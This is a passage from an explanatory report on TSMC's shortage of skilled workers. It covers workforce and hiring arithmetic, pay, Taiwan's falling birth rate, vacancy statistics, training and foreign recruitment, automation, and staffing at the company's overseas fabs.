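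The pipelines have also caused a political argument. SETN reported that the opposition Kuomintang had thrown flour and water balloons in a legislative committee to block the infrastructure programme that pays for the pipelines, and a governing-party legislator, Hsu Chih-chieh, said the Kuomintang owed the public an apology. The party was fighting the whole programme, which also covers railways and many other projects, so the protest doesn't show that it opposed connecting reservoirs.

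Farmers have the strongest complaint because they are still under pressure to use less water, even with more supply for industry. TSMC acknowledges in its climate report that its expansion could affect water for farms and homes when rain is short. It is responding by turning to more reclaimed and desalinated water, which should help once the plants are running, provided the company's demand does not grow faster than their output.

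## Why TSMC is short of skilled people

TSMC needs more skilled people mainly because it is growing fast in a country where fewer people reach adulthood each year. Few of its employees leave, and it pays far more than most Taiwanese employers. The hardest people to find are engineers who have already brought a new process node into production. Technicians and construction workers are also scarce, and many work for TSMC's suppliers, which pay much less.

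### The people a fab needs

"Talent" covers a wide range of jobs. The training times in the table are rough, since they vary by company and by person.

| Job | Main work | Time to become fully useful |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | Runs and maintains equipment, usually in shifts | Months |
| Equipment engineer | Installs tools, keeps them running and works out why they fail | About a year |
| Process engineer | Sets and adjusts one type of step, such as etching | One to two years |
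| Packaging engineer | Joins processors and memory without warping or cracking them | One to several years |
| Yield engineer | Finds out which of many hundreds of steps is ruining chips | Several years |
| Researcher | Develops the next process node | Several years after a master's degree or doctorate |
| Manager | Runs a team, a production line or a whole fab | Often ten years or more |

Even the simpler jobs take time to learn. SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, trains its recruits from Tainan in Taichung for three to nine months, according to *永康就業10月科技人才徵才月 台積電等首辦南科招募面談* (于, 2026).

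TSMC also depends on the people who build its fabs, most of whom work for other companies. 張嘉誠 listed five trades in a report on a job fair that TSMC held for 21 of these companies in August 2026. Civil workers put up the building, and mechanical and electrical workers install its power, pipes and ventilation. Others fit the systems for gases, chemicals and ultrapure water, connect the chipmaking tools to them ("hook-up"), or install the automated equipment. TSMC had more than ten construction sites under way in Taiwan in June (高, 2026, *台積電又被抓出來講！魏哲家揭AI晶片荒真相 4大瓶頸「到處都是」*), so all the sites need these trades at about the same time.

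### Why TSMC can't simply buy experience

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple formula shows why the engineers who raise it are so valuable:

**yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)**

Here *e* is about 2.718. Suppose a large AI processor has an area of 8 square centimetres and the fab leaves one fatal defect in every 10 square centimetres. About 45 per cent of the processors will work. If engineers halve the number of defects, 67 per cent will work, which gives customers almost 50 per cent more processors from the same wafers. For a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, the same improvement raises the yield only from 90 to 95 per cent. The formula assumes that defects land at random, and designers can rescue some flawed chips by switching off the damaged parts, but fewer defects still mean more working chips.

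Finding the cause of a defect is slow, because an engineer who changes an early step may wait months to see the full effect on finished chips. Engineers shorten the wait by running part of the process or testing simple patterns, but some problems appear only when all the steps are combined. TSMC also uses machine learning to inspect wafers for defects and detect equipment failures, according to its 2025 annual report, but someone still has to decide what to change.

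Hardly anyone outside the company has this experience with the newest nodes. Engineers at Samsung and Intel have worked on comparable technology, but with different recipes, and trade-secret law limits what they can bring to TSMC. TSMC therefore mostly develops its own people. In 2025 it filled 90 per cent of its management posts by promotion and 64 per cent of all its vacancies by internal transfer, according to its sustainability report.

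At the end of February 2026, the average employee had been with TSMC for 8.9 years, long enough to have seen the 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm nodes all enter production. But many employees are much newer. TSMC's permanent workforce grew from 65,133 at the end of 2021 to 90,557 at the end of 2025, so at least 28 per cent of its people joined during those four years. The true share is higher because TSMC also replaced people who left.

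Training these newcomers takes up experienced employees' time. By the end of 2025, TSMC had certified 16,126 "buddies", colleagues who help new staff settle in. The company attributes 70 per cent of learning to experience, 20 per cent to guidance from others and 10 per cent to formal teaching. A new fab therefore needs a core of experienced people from the start, and moving them there leaves fewer to train recruits at the fab they left.

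### TSMC's workforce and the number it must hire

TSMC had 91,353 permanent employees on February 28, 2026. About 45,100 were professionals, mostly engineers, 25,100 were technicians, 11,500 were assistant engineers or clerical staff, and 9,700 were managers. Exactly half of the workforce had a master's degree as their highest qualification, 30 per cent had a bachelor's degree, 10 per cent had finished only high school, and 3.6 per cent had a doctorate. At the end of 2025, 86 per cent of TSMC's permanent employees worked in Taiwan.

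The number of people a company must hire is a simple sum:

**hires needed = growth in posts + departures**

TSMC says it hired 9,225 people in 2025. Almost three-quarters of that hiring was for growth, as its permanent workforce increased by 6,732. The rest roughly matches the number of people who left, which was about 2,530 based on a turnover rate of 2.9 per cent and an average workforce of about 87,200.

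The next table applies the calculation to 2026, starting from 90,557 people. Growth of 8 per cent would repeat 2025, and turnover of 7 per cent is close to TSMC's 2021 rate. The figures are rounded to the nearest 50.

| Growth in workforce | Turnover | New posts | Departures | Hires needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 0 | 2,650 | 2,650 |
| 8% | 2.9% | 7,250 | 2,750 | 10,000 |
| 8% | 7% | 7,250 | 6,600 | 13,850 |
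| 12% | 2.9% | 10,850 | 2,800 | 13,650 |

TSMC would have little trouble finding enough staff if it weren't growing. Persuading more people to stay wouldn't help much, because so few leave already. New staff leave more often, but only 5.7 per cent left within their first year, or roughly 500 people from an intake the size of 2025's. If growth speeds up, though, TSMC could easily need 50 per cent more recruits than it hired in 2025. The new Kaohsiung fab's 7,000 jobs alone slightly exceed the growth in the whole company's headcount that year.

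TSMC's workforce grew by only 796 in the first two months of 2026, a pace that would add about 4,800 people over a full year. Those two months may be a poor guide to the full year, because many graduates start work in the summer or autumn.

### What TSMC pays

News reports use several different figures for TSMC's pay. These are for 2025, converted at about NT$31.5 to the US dollar.

| Measure | NT$ | US$ |
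|---|---|---|
| Average pay and benefits, worldwide | 4.33 million | 137,000 |
| Average pay, non-managerial staff in Taiwan | 4.07 million | 129,000 |
| Median pay, non-managerial staff in Taiwan | 3.16 million | 100,000 |
| Median pay, all staff worldwide | 2.95 million | 94,000 |
| New engineers with a master's degree, Taiwan | Over 2 million | Over 63,000 |
| Production workers, Taiwan | Over 1 million | Over 31,000 |

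*TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*, from TaiwanPlus, uses the highest of these measures in its headline. That figure includes benefits, and a few very large salaries raise it, so the medians are a better guide to what a typical employee earns.

The median pay of TSMC's employees worldwide rose by almost 20 per cent in a year, according to *台積電全球員工破9萬！薪酬中位數295萬「年增近2成」再創新高* (閔, 2026). Much of this increase probably comes from TSMC's record profits, although rising pay is often a sign that workers are scarce. Wei told shareholders on June 4, 2026 that profit-sharing had grown by roughly 30 per cent a year since 2023, according to *TSMC chairman upbeat on growth outlook as stock surges over 150%* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). A new engineer with a master's degree has a base salary of about NT$63,900 a month, according to *碩士起薪6.39萬！台積電員工「超狂薪水結構」曝 滿2年年薪衝破200萬* (三立新聞網, 2026). That is about NT$767,000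 a year, so bonuses, profit-sharing and allowances make up more than 60 per cent of total pay.

### Fewer young people

Taiwan recorded 153,820 births in 2021 and 107,812 in 2025, a fall of 30 per cent in four years. Wei told the same shareholders' meeting that he worried there would not be enough engineers and technicians in future. The people TSMC is hiring now were born around the turn of the century, so the recent fall in births did not cause the shortage in 2026. A baby born in 2025 would not finish a master's degree until about 2049.

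Those groups were already shrinking, as the number of university freshmen shows. The table combines two education ministry forecasts, one from 2025 reported by the Taipei Times and one reported in *Taiwan university freshman population to fall 26% by 2041* (Chen and Ko, 2026).

| Academic year starting | University freshmen |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 270,000 |
| 2025 | 205,000 |
| 2028 (2025 forecast) | 173,000 |
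| 2030 (2025 forecast) | 209,000 |
| 2041 (2026 forecast) | 151,000 |

The dip in 2028 and the rebound in 2030 are partly due to the Chinese zodiac. Many parents avoid having children in a Year of the Tiger, such as 2010, and prefer a Year of the Dragon, such as 2012. The dip will reach TSMC's supply of engineers with master's degrees around 2034. The numbers will probably drop sharply again soon after the newer forecast ends, when children born in 2025 reach university.

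If TSMC's hiring is divided among countries in the same proportions as its workforce, it recruits about 8,000 people a year in Taiwan. That equals 3.9 per cent of freshmen in 2025, and the same number would equal 5.3 per cent of freshmen in 2041. TSMC could probably meet its needs as that share rises by hiring people away from other employers.

The number of future technicians is falling too. Senior high school enrolment fell by about 77,000, or 12.7 per cent, between 2020 and 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's student population drops 6.7% in 5 years amid low birth rate* (2026).

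Students have partly made up for this by moving into technical subjects. The share of higher education students in science and technology rose by 4.4 percentage points in five years, to 48.4 per cent, according to *Taiwan tertiary student population has fallen 21.8% in 14 years* (Hsu and Ko, 2026). Their number still fell slightly, because total enrolment dropped from about 1.2 million to 1.057 million. In 2025, engineering had 202,000 students and information technology had 85,000. If students take an average of three and a half years to finish a course, the two fields produce roughly 80,000 graduates a year. Chipmakers can recruit only some of them, because many go into software, construction, machinery or military service.

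Doctoral enrolment peaked at about 34,000 in 2010 and had fallen below 30,000 by the end of that decade. Taiwan News reported that universities were running fewer research projects because they lacked doctoral researchers, and that too few new academics were replacing those who retired. Only about 3,300 of TSMC's employees have doctorates, so this shortage matters less for running fabs than for research. It also makes it harder for universities to teach the next engineers.

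Some workers leave Taiwan. The government's statistics office counted roughly 740,000 Taiwanese working abroad in 2019, about half of them in China, before the pandemic brought many home. The count covers every occupation, so it is only weak evidence of how many chip workers Taiwan has lost.

Wei said that TSMC's employees have a birth rate roughly five times the national average, but this figure is too high. According to the company's sustainability report, its staff in Taiwan make up 0.54 per cent of people aged 20 to 64 and had 2.2 per cent of the country's babies in 2025, a ratio of about four. That ratio is also too high, because every baby has two parents. If a group with average fertility made up 0.54 per cent of adults and all their partners worked elsewhere, the group would have about 1.1 per cent of the babies. TSMC's rate is therefore nearer to twice the average, and it is above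 average partly because few of its staff are over 50.

### What the vacancy figures show

The best-known figure for the shortage, 34,000 workers in May 2025, comes from a report by 104 Job Bank, a large recruitment website, and the government-backed Industrial Technology Research Institute. FTV News' *34,000 job openings available in Taiwan’s semiconductor industry* more accurately described the figure as vacancies, while the Tribune's *Taiwan's semiconductor talent shortage reaches 34,000 in May* called it a shortage.

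Chip industry openings averaged 47,000 a month, more than 20 per cent above the previous year, according to 104 Job Bank's 2026 report, cited in Focus Taiwan's *Semiconductor firms boost hiring, broaden talent search* (2026). The rise from 34,000 to 47,000 looks larger than that, perhaps because one figure is for a single month and the other is an average.

Both reports count job adverts on one website rather than surveying a sample of companies. The figures miss people whom companies hire directly, and they may include duplicate adverts, "always hiring" notices and jobs that an employer would fill only with an exceptional candidate. They also count jobs that are filled within a week, which don't indicate a shortage.

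A rough check suggests how much this could matter:

**openings at any time = hires per year × years needed to fill each post**

If a typical post took three months to fill, 47,000 openings would mean the industry was hiring 188,000 people a year. That isn't plausible for an industry that employs somewhat more than 300,000. Either many posts stay open much longer or the count includes many adverts that don't correspond to a separate job, and probably both are true. The government's statistics office uses a better method, asking a sample of employers how many posts they are trying to fill, but it groups chips with other electronic components.

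The job adverts are more useful for showing what kind of worker employers want. 104 found that demand was shifting from running production lines towards supporting fab construction, assembling machinery and improving yield, as one would expect during a building boom. About 60 per cent of the adverts for operating and maintenance jobs accepted a degree in any subject, according to 三立新聞網's *跟魏哲家一起上班！晶圓廠職缺高達4.7萬個 6成需求不限科系* (2026). Employers often relax their requirements when they can't find the people they want, though some of these jobs may never have needed a technical degree.

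A job fair in Chiayi on August 29, 2026 suggests that a lack of applicants is only part of the problem. 陳致愷 reported that 22 TSMC suppliers offered nearly 1,000 jobs there and more than 600 people came. Almost half of them found a match, which probably means a provisional offer. That left about 300 people without a match and some 700 jobs still open. If the only problem were too few people, nearly everyone who came should have found work. Some must have lacked the right skills or turned down the pay, the hours or the location.

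### Who else is hiring

TSMC competes with many other employers for recruits. 于 reported that a public job centre in Tainan arranged recruitment events in October 2026 for the packaging companies ASE and SPIL, the server maker Wiwynn and the electronics company Garmin. TSMC held interviews at the science park's offices in Tainan for the first time. United Microelectronics, which was planning to expand in the park, was recruiting at its own plant two days a week. Garmin alone wanted 500 operators and offered parents NT$10,000 a month for each child up to age six.

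Foreign companies compete with TSMC for different kinds of engineers. Micron employs more than 10,000 people in Taiwan, and its memory plants need many of the same process and equipment engineers as TSMC. Nvidia mostly hires designers and software engineers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it planned a design centre in Taiwan with at least 1,000 engineers. Nvidia's hiring affects TSMC's fabs less directly, but Nvidia and TSMC both want the best electrical engineering graduates.

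Chinese companies have tried to recruit experienced people from Taiwan for years, sometimes at several times their Taiwanese pay. In 2021 the labour ministry told recruitment websites to remove adverts for jobs in China. In March 2025, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese technology companies for recruiting engineers illegally, in some cases through firms that hid their Chinese ownership. Few people can be leaving TSMC for China, since only about 2,500 left the company for any reason in 2025, but losing even a few senior people can matter a great deal. For example, Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, worked for Samsung and later became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry.

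Small suppliers, by contrast, lose staff to TSMC. Many of the jobs at the Chiayi fair started at NT$40,000 a month, and some paid more than NT$60,000. With a bonus of three months' pay, NT$40,000 a month comes to NT$600,000 a year, while TSMC's production workers earn over NT$1 million. SPIL offers new process engineers about NT$48,700 a month, almost a quarter less than TSMC's base salary for engineers with master's degrees, and TSMC's bonuses are much larger.

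When TSMC hires a technician from a supplier, the industry gains no workers, and the supplier may finish its next job late. TSMC clearly recognises this, since it has been organising recruitment for its suppliers. In September 2026 it brought 25 of them to a job fair at National Cheng Kung University in Tainan, where they offered more than 2,200 jobs in central and southern Taiwan, according to 三立新聞網's *相信魏哲家！台積電25家頂級供應商南下搶人 月薪上看8.5萬* (2026). Some of the construction and electrical jobs paid up to NT$85,000 a month, which suggests experienced builders are especially hard to find.

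### Why Pingtung finds it hard to keep graduates

Pingtung is next to Kaohsiung, which has many more universities and employers and now a 2 nm fab. Young people from Pingtung can move there, or sometimes commute, and earn far more at TSMC than at most local companies. Couples have another reason to choose the city, because both partners usually need jobs. People who leave to study often meet a partner and make friends elsewhere, so an employer in Pingtung has to offer them something better than they already have.

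Pingtung County also lost a college in 2014, when Kao Fong College of Digital Contents became the first higher education institution in Taiwan to close, Chen and Ko reported. Another 16 private institutions have closed across Taiwan since then, and the head of a union for private school staff expects a further wave around 2028. Rural colleges are especially vulnerable because they rely on students from areas with shrinking populations.

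Good jobs could bring young families to Pingtung, as they have to Hsinchu. Jeff Lin, a vice-president of the Industrial Technology Research Institute, told FTV News that Hsinchu was basically the only part of Taiwan where the birth rate was rising. Young engineers have been moving to Hsinchu since its science park opened in 1980, and many have raised children there. But Hsinchu already had two leading technical universities, and its park has had more than four decades to grow. Pingtung's new zone is much smaller, and its companies will need workers long before any extra children grow up.

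### Too few people, or not good enough jobs?

Wei and Lin both blame the low birth rate. Critics of the industry point to working conditions, saying that companies want people to accept long hours, night shifts and constant pressure, and then complain when too few apply.

The critics have a good point about working conditions. Technicians in Taiwanese fabs commonly work 12-hour shifts, and engineers may have to answer calls at night when a tool breaks down. In April 2026, overtime in electronic components manufacturing was the highest for that month in 47 years, according to a CNA headline. But overtime is consistent with both explanations. Companies use it when they can't find enough workers, and it makes the work less attractive, which can worsen the shortage.

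TSMC's low turnover suggests that most of its staff find the pay and hours acceptable. In its 2025 survey, which 88 per cent of permanent staff answered, 84 per cent of respondents considered their overall pay reasonable, compared with 57 per cent at leading technology companies elsewhere. But the survey is TSMC's own, and the question was about pay rather than hours. Turnover also doesn't count people who never applied. And some employees may stay mainly for the money, because TSMC pays out profit-sharing the following year and those who leave early can lose it.

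TSMC also seems to come close to its hiring targets. In early 2025 it said it planned to recruit about 8,000 people in Taiwan that year, and its worldwide hiring total implies that it recruited roughly that many. Its shortage of new graduates is therefore mostly a worry about the future. The shortage of experienced engineers is more immediate, and higher pay can do little about it because engineers gain that experience only through time on a production line.

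黃丙喜, the honorary president of a public-interest association, replied to Wei in an ETtoday column, arguing that a smaller population need not be a crisis and that Taiwan should rely on automation, better training and older workers instead of expensive payments to parents. He also wrote that smart manufacturing had halved the number of workers in Taiwanese factories and doubled their output. That has not happened at TSMC, which is already highly automated. Between 2021 and 2025 its workforce grew by 39 per cent while its output, measured in wafer layers, rose by about 20 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the extra people were working on new nodes or preparing fabs that had not yet opened, but automation has clearly not removed the need for more staff.

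His argument about people whom the industry neglects is stronger. Only 6.5 per cent of TSMC's permanent employees are over 50. Women made up 27.8 per cent of the new graduates it hired for technical jobs in 2025, and the company says far fewer women than men are available as engineers. If its hiring reflects the supply, getting as many women as men into the profession would give Taiwan about 44 per cent more young engineers. Schools and universities would need years to achieve that, but a higher birth rate would take even longer to help. Shorter or more flexible shifts could bring in some women and older people who already have the skills.

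Pay matters most for suppliers and builders. Higher pay would attract more workers, though most would come from other Taiwanese employers, since unemployment is below 3.5 per cent. TSMC could easily afford to help. If its suppliers gave 50,000 workers another NT$10,000 a month each and passed on the whole cost, TSMC would pay an extra NT$6 billion a year, or about 0.16 per cent of its 2025 revenue.

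## How TSMC and the government try to find more workers

TSMC and the government are training more engineers, recruiting foreigners, paying staff well to stay and automating fab work. Most of these measures are small compared with the roughly 8,000 people TSMC recruits in Taiwan each year. The largest, an increase in university places, takes two to six years to produce an engineer. TSMC's plants abroad employ thousands of people who would probably never have worked in Taiwan, but the company also temporarily sends some of its most experienced staff there.

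| Measure | Approximate size | Time before it helps |
|---|---|---|
| First four semiconductor colleges | 400 postgraduates a year | Two years or more |
| Larger university quotas | 10,000 extra places a year, not only for chips | Two to six years |
| TSMC internships | 413 job offers in 2025 | Up to about two years |
| Foreign recruits to TSMC in Taiwan | 400 a year | Months |
| Lower staff turnover at TSMC | 500 fewer departures in 2025 | Immediate |

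### Colleges and student quotas

In 2021 Taiwan passed a law that lets public universities set up semiconductor colleges with company money, which the government matches. The first four, at National Taiwan, Tsing Hua, Yang Ming Chiao Tung and Cheng Kung universities, together planned to admit about 400 master's and doctoral students a year. If every graduate joined TSMC, they would make up about 5 per cent of the people it hires in Taiwan each year, but the colleges' other sponsors also want to hire them. The colleges probably matter more for research, where a few dozen extra people with doctorates can make a difference.

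Newer programmes are even smaller. Tunghai, a private university in Taichung, has started a master's course in semiconductor engineering with 15 students and plans a full college, SETN reported in September 2026. A founder of the computer maker Inventec gave it NT$100 million (about US$3.2 million) for buildings and equipment.

Since 2021, the education ministry has also let universities admit up to 10 per cent more undergraduates and up to 15 per cent more postgraduates in chips, AI and related subjects, creating roughly 10,000 extra places a year. An undergraduate who took one of these places in 2021 could have graduated in 2025 but would not finish a master's degree until 2027, so TSMC has yet to see most of the benefit.

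Extra university places do not increase the number of young people, so the quotas mostly move students from other subjects, or from weaker universities to stronger ones. This is good for TSMC but speeds up the closure of small private colleges. Universities also need people to teach the larger classes, and industry pays those people much better.

The government has a bigger target for AI. According to Taiwan's Presidential Office, President Lai said in March 2026 that its ten AI infrastructure initiatives aim to train 500,000 professionals by 2040. That would be more than 30,000 a year, but they would work across the whole economy, and many would come from the same group of mathematically able students that chipmakers want to hire.

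Retraining could work faster. Fang Leuh, chairman of the foundry Vanguard International Semiconductor, said in July 2026 that 40 per cent of Taiwan's graduates work in jobs unrelated to their studies, CNA reported. The executive director of Taiwan's chip industry association suggested retraining them. Engineers are probably less likely than other graduates to leave their field. But if even 20 per cent of the roughly 80,000 engineering and computing graduates each year did so, that would be 16,000 people, twice as many as TSMC hires in Taiwan each year. Retraining won't bring back the ones who left because they preferred other work.

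### TSMC's own training

TSMC tries to reach students before they choose an employer. In the summer of 2026, it supported semiconductor courses at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University open to undergraduates from all over Taiwan, according to TechNews. Such courses can attract students whose own universities teach little about chipmaking, though a summer course can only introduce the subject.

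TSMC's internships lead more directly to jobs. It took 1,028 interns in 2025, up from 415 in 2021, and offered jobs to 413 of them, up from 154. Even if all 413 accept, they will make up less than 5 per cent of a year's hiring. Many would presumably have applied anyway, so the main benefit may be that TSMC can judge them over a summer instead of in an interview.

New engineers learn the basics at a training centre in Taichung that TSMC opened in 2021, then learn the rest on the job. Employees averaged 90 hours of training in 2025, below the company's target of 92. The total, about 8.2 million hours, equals about 4,100 people working full-time for a year. TSMC spent NT$1.38 billion (US$44 million) on training, excluding the trainees' lost working time, which almost certainly cost it more.

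### Vocational training in the south

Southern Taiwan will need a lot of new technicians. Under a long-running government scheme, students can spend three years at a vocational high school and four at a university of technology while working for a company that sponsors them, so a factory can employ them years before they graduate. Students who want to become engineers now have more choice in the south, since both National Sun Yat-sen University in Kaohsiung and National Cheng Kung University in Tainan have semiconductor colleges.

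TSMC's planned training centre in Pingtung would bring training closer to the people Wei wants to keep there. It would have to train about 540 people a year to supply half of the zone's expected 5,400 workers over five years. That seems achievable if they are mostly technicians on courses lasting a few months. The centre would do less for children in Pingtung whose schools are short of teachers, and a teenager who falls behind in mathematics at 14 is unlikely to become a process engineer.

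### Recruiting foreigners

Foreign professionals normally need an employer to sponsor their work permit. In most cases they also need a master's degree, or a bachelor's degree and two years' experience. The usual minimum salary has long been NT$47,971 a month (about US$1,520). People with special skills or high pay can instead apply for an Employment Gold Card, which combines a visa, a residence permit and permission to work for any employer. Taiwan has issued more than 10,000 of these cards since 2018, but only some went to people in the chip industry.

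When Lai mentioned the easing in Pingtung, he was probably referring to amendments that took effect in January 2026. Foreigners who graduate from a Taiwanese university can now work for two years without applying for a permit. Graduates of many leading foreign universities no longer need two years' work experience. The government also runs courses for students from countries such as Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines, with scholarships that commit them to working in Taiwan afterwards. This is sensible because students who have lived in Taiwan for several years usually speak some Mandarin and know whether they like living there.

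TSMC's Taiwanese fabs had 1,928 foreign employees in 2025, about 2.5 per cent of the company's staff in Taiwan. Foreigners made up 4.3 per cent of new hires, or roughly 400 people, so their share of the workforce is rising. Doubling that intake would add only about 400 more people a year. TSMC visited 19 American universities in 2025 and held events with universities in Japan, Germany, Poland, Singapore, Malaysia and India, though some of the people it recruits this way will work at its plants abroad.

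The minimum salary keeps many suppliers out of this market. Many of them offer starting pay about a sixth below the usual minimum, and a technician's job might not count as professional work at any salary. TSMC can easily pay the minimum, but the companies that have the most trouble hiring often cannot. Lowering the minimum would help them, though Taiwanese workers could reasonably object that the suppliers should raise their pay first.

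Pay also limits whom TSMC itself can attract. Its starting pay for engineers is very high for someone from Vietnam or India but well below what good engineers can earn in the United States. Language is a harder problem, because people on the factory floor use Mandarin when dealing with faults, often quickly and at night. TSMC subsidises Mandarin lessons, but only 72 people received subsidies in 2025, an average of about NT$15,500 each. Some foreign employees, such as ethnic Chinese from Malaysia, would not need lessons.

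Foreign engineers with children need schools and often a job for the other parent. The science parks in Hsinchu and Tainan have schools with bilingual classes, and international schools are mostly in the big cities. These families would find it much easier to settle in Hsinchu than in Pingtung, so foreign recruitment would do especially little to meet Wei's request to the county.

### Keeping the staff it has

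TSMC's simplest and most successful measure is to pay people a lot of money. It approved NT$206.1 billion in bonuses and profit-sharing for its Taiwanese operations in 2025, or about NT$2.6 million (US$84,000) per employee. More than 85 per cent of staff have also joined its share purchase plan, in which TSMC adds 15 per cent to what they spend. Turnover fell from 3.5 to 2.9 per cent that year, so TSMC had about 500 fewer people to replace.

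Cutting turnover by another percentage point would mean only about 900 fewer hires a year. The low rate may also rise in a long slump in AI spending, because bonuses depend on profits and would shrink, although TSMC would then need fewer new people.

TSMC could keep more of its employees who become parents. Of the 577 employees in Taiwan due back from unpaid parental leave in 2025, 510 returned on time or early. Of the 572 who had returned in 2024, 49 (8.6 per cent) had left by the end of 2025. That rate is high for TSMC, even considering that it covers more than a year for most of them. Still, the 67 who did not return on time and the 49 who left after returning total only 116 people.

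TSMC's family benefits include leave for fertility treatment and egg freezing, and four kindergartens open from 7 am to 8 pm. The kindergartens have 528 places in total, enough for about one in twenty of employees' children aged two to six.

TSMC employees in Taiwan had 2,686 babies in 2021 and 2,331 in 2025, a drop of 13 per cent while the company's workforce was growing fast. Births per employee have therefore fallen sharply since the benefits programme began in 2022, though they might have fallen further without it. TSMC cites its share of Taiwan's births as evidence that the benefits work, but that share rose from 1.7 per cent in 2021 to 2.2 per cent in 2025 only because births elsewhere in Taiwan fell faster. The benefits give employees a good reason to stay, but there is no sign that they will produce more engineers.

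### What automation does and doesn't replace

Modern fabs already move wafers by overhead rail and use software to assign each batch to a tool. One of TSMC's newer systems, installed in all its new fabs, monitors tools and predicts faults. Another automates much of the testing that a new tool must pass before production. In 2025 TSMC launched a system that restarts wafer transport after an earthquake, so fewer people have to climb up and retrieve wafers by hand.

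TSMC describes the benefits of these systems mainly as faster production, quicker recovery and better safety, rather than a reduced need for workers. Revenue per employee rose by about 70 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but headcount grew faster than output of wafer layers. Much of the rise in revenue came from higher prices and newer chips. TSMC could have needed many more people without automation, but neither comparison measures this.

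Much of the remaining work is physical. An average of 57,737 contractors a day entered TSMC's sites in 2025, including construction sites for new fabs in Taiwan. That is almost two-thirds the number of permanent employees. People still connect pipes, install tools weighing many tonnes, open them for repair and replace worn parts. Robots can do some of this more easily in a finished fab, where the layout is fixed, than on a building site that changes every week.

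Engineering decisions are the other large part. *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO* (Chen, 2026) reports on a September 2026 forum where Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, discussed how reliable AI is for making decisions. The title makes a good point, because software can learn to recognise a known defect from thousands of examples, but a new process node has few examples and produces unfamiliar defects. AI can still help by suggesting causes and planning experiments, and it is improving quickly. In the next few years, it seems more likely to let yield engineers each handle more problems than to replace them.

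### Who works in the plants abroad

About 12,350 of TSMC's permanent employees, some of them Taiwanese on assignment, worked outside Taiwan at the end of 2025. In mid-2024, about half of the roughly 2,200 people at TSMC's Arizona site had come from Taiwan. The company's first Japanese fab relied less on workers from Taiwan. The plan was for about 300 of its 1,700 workers to come from TSMC and 200 from Sony, TSMC's local partner.

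A new fab needs these people because it copies a process that engineers in Taiwan have already got working. A senior TSMC engineer said in a talk at National Taiwan University that a process fresh from research may yield only 20 to 30 per cent working chips, so a "mother fab" in Hsinchu raises the yield before TSMC transfers the process to its volume fabs. When the receiving fab is in Arizona, someone who knows the process has to go there to set it up.

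The company also sent some 600 American engineers to train in Taiwan, many for a year or more, before the first Arizona fab opened. In 2025 its American employees averaged 198 hours of training, compared with 87 for its Taiwanese employees. Some of the extra training was inevitable at a new site, and it should fall as the Americans gain experience and train one another.

Local technicians are harder to find in Arizona, where few people have worked in a fab. TSMC began an apprenticeship programme there in April 2025 and trained about 130 people in its first year. By December, 35 apprentices had completed more than 1,500 hours of work and passed their first courses, and eight equipment technicians had earned maintenance certificates. The programme is well designed but far too small for the site TSMC is planning.

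陳 (2026) reports in *台積電赴美帶動一座新城！規模是北士科40倍，為何20萬美國退伍軍人成關鍵？* that the head of Arizona's office in Taiwan has suggested hiring military veterans to fill the gap. The 200,000 in the title is roughly the number of people who leave the American forces each year. Many have maintained complicated equipment and worked night shifts, so they could make good technicians, although only a small fraction will want to live in Phoenix.

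### Disputes over working culture

TSMC and local unions disagreed over who should build the company's first Arizona fab. In 2023 TSMC delayed production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install its tools, and sought visas for about 500 specialists from Taiwan. The unions accused it of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper labour. TSMC and the unions agreed on training, safety and hiring that December, and the fab began volume production in late 2024, earlier than the revised date.

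At the fab, American engineers complained of long hours, strict hierarchy and meetings in Mandarin, while some Taiwanese managers thought the Americans were unwilling to work hard enough. In 2024 a group of current and former employees sued TSMC, alleging that it favoured Taiwanese and Mandarin-speaking staff. The company denies discriminating. TSMC's heavy reliance on people from Taiwan made this conflict likely, because the people who knew the process usually shared a language that their American colleagues didn't speak.

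Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, was pessimistic about such projects in a 2024 interview published by the Taiwan FactCheck Center. He said Taiwanese companies had always been weak at operating abroad because their culture did not suit it. He thought employees in Taiwan were more willing than Americans to put the company's long-term interests ahead of their own. But TSMC has since said that its first Arizona fab achieves yields comparable to those in Taiwan. Either the culture works better abroad than Young expected, or TSMC can do without some of it, perhaps with a lot of help from the staff it sent over.

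In a 2024 talk, Jason Wang, who directs TSMC's supply chain for advanced packaging, listed cultural differences among the company's operating challenges and discussed the Arizona project, according to a student's report in Lai's *Insights into TSMC's Innovations*. TSMC tries to reduce the problem through training. In 2025 it ran 166 classes on working across cultures, with 3,157 attendances.

### The gap in management

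At the September 2026 forum, Mii also said TSMC's expansion abroad faced a talent management gap. He discussed management and cross-disciplinary skills, among other subjects, according to *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii* (Chen, 2026). Mii therefore probably meant that TSMC lacks people who can lead a fab in another country, which is a narrower problem than the general shortage of engineers Wei described in June.

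People who can manage a fab in Arizona are bound to be rare, because they have to understand the process, deal with American law and unions, and persuade staff who can easily find other jobs. TSMC promotes from within, so most of its managers built their careers in Taiwan, where they needed few of those skills.

The company also seems to have few managers to spare. At the end of 2025 it had identified possible successors for 50.7 per cent of its posts at fab director level and above, which met its target of 50 per cent. Lacking a successor doesn't mean a post is vacant, but each new fab creates more senior posts, and the target for 2030 is only 60 per cent. Promoting more Americans and Japanese would help, though someone hired as a graduate in 2021 may not be ready to run a fab until well into the 2030s.

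### Do the plants abroad ease Taiwan's shortage?

Whether a fab in Arizona eases the worker shortage in Taiwan depends on what TSMC would have done otherwise. Suppose the fab needs 2,200 people, and half of them come from Taiwan at first. If TSMC would otherwise have built it in Taiwan, where Taiwanese workers would fill nearly every job, building in Arizona uses about 1,100 fewer of them. The difference grows to about 1,760 if the share from Taiwan later falls to a fifth, which is close to the plan for Japan. But if TSMC would not have built the fab at all without pressure from Washington, the fab takes 1,100 workers out of Taiwan at first, and 440 once the share falls.

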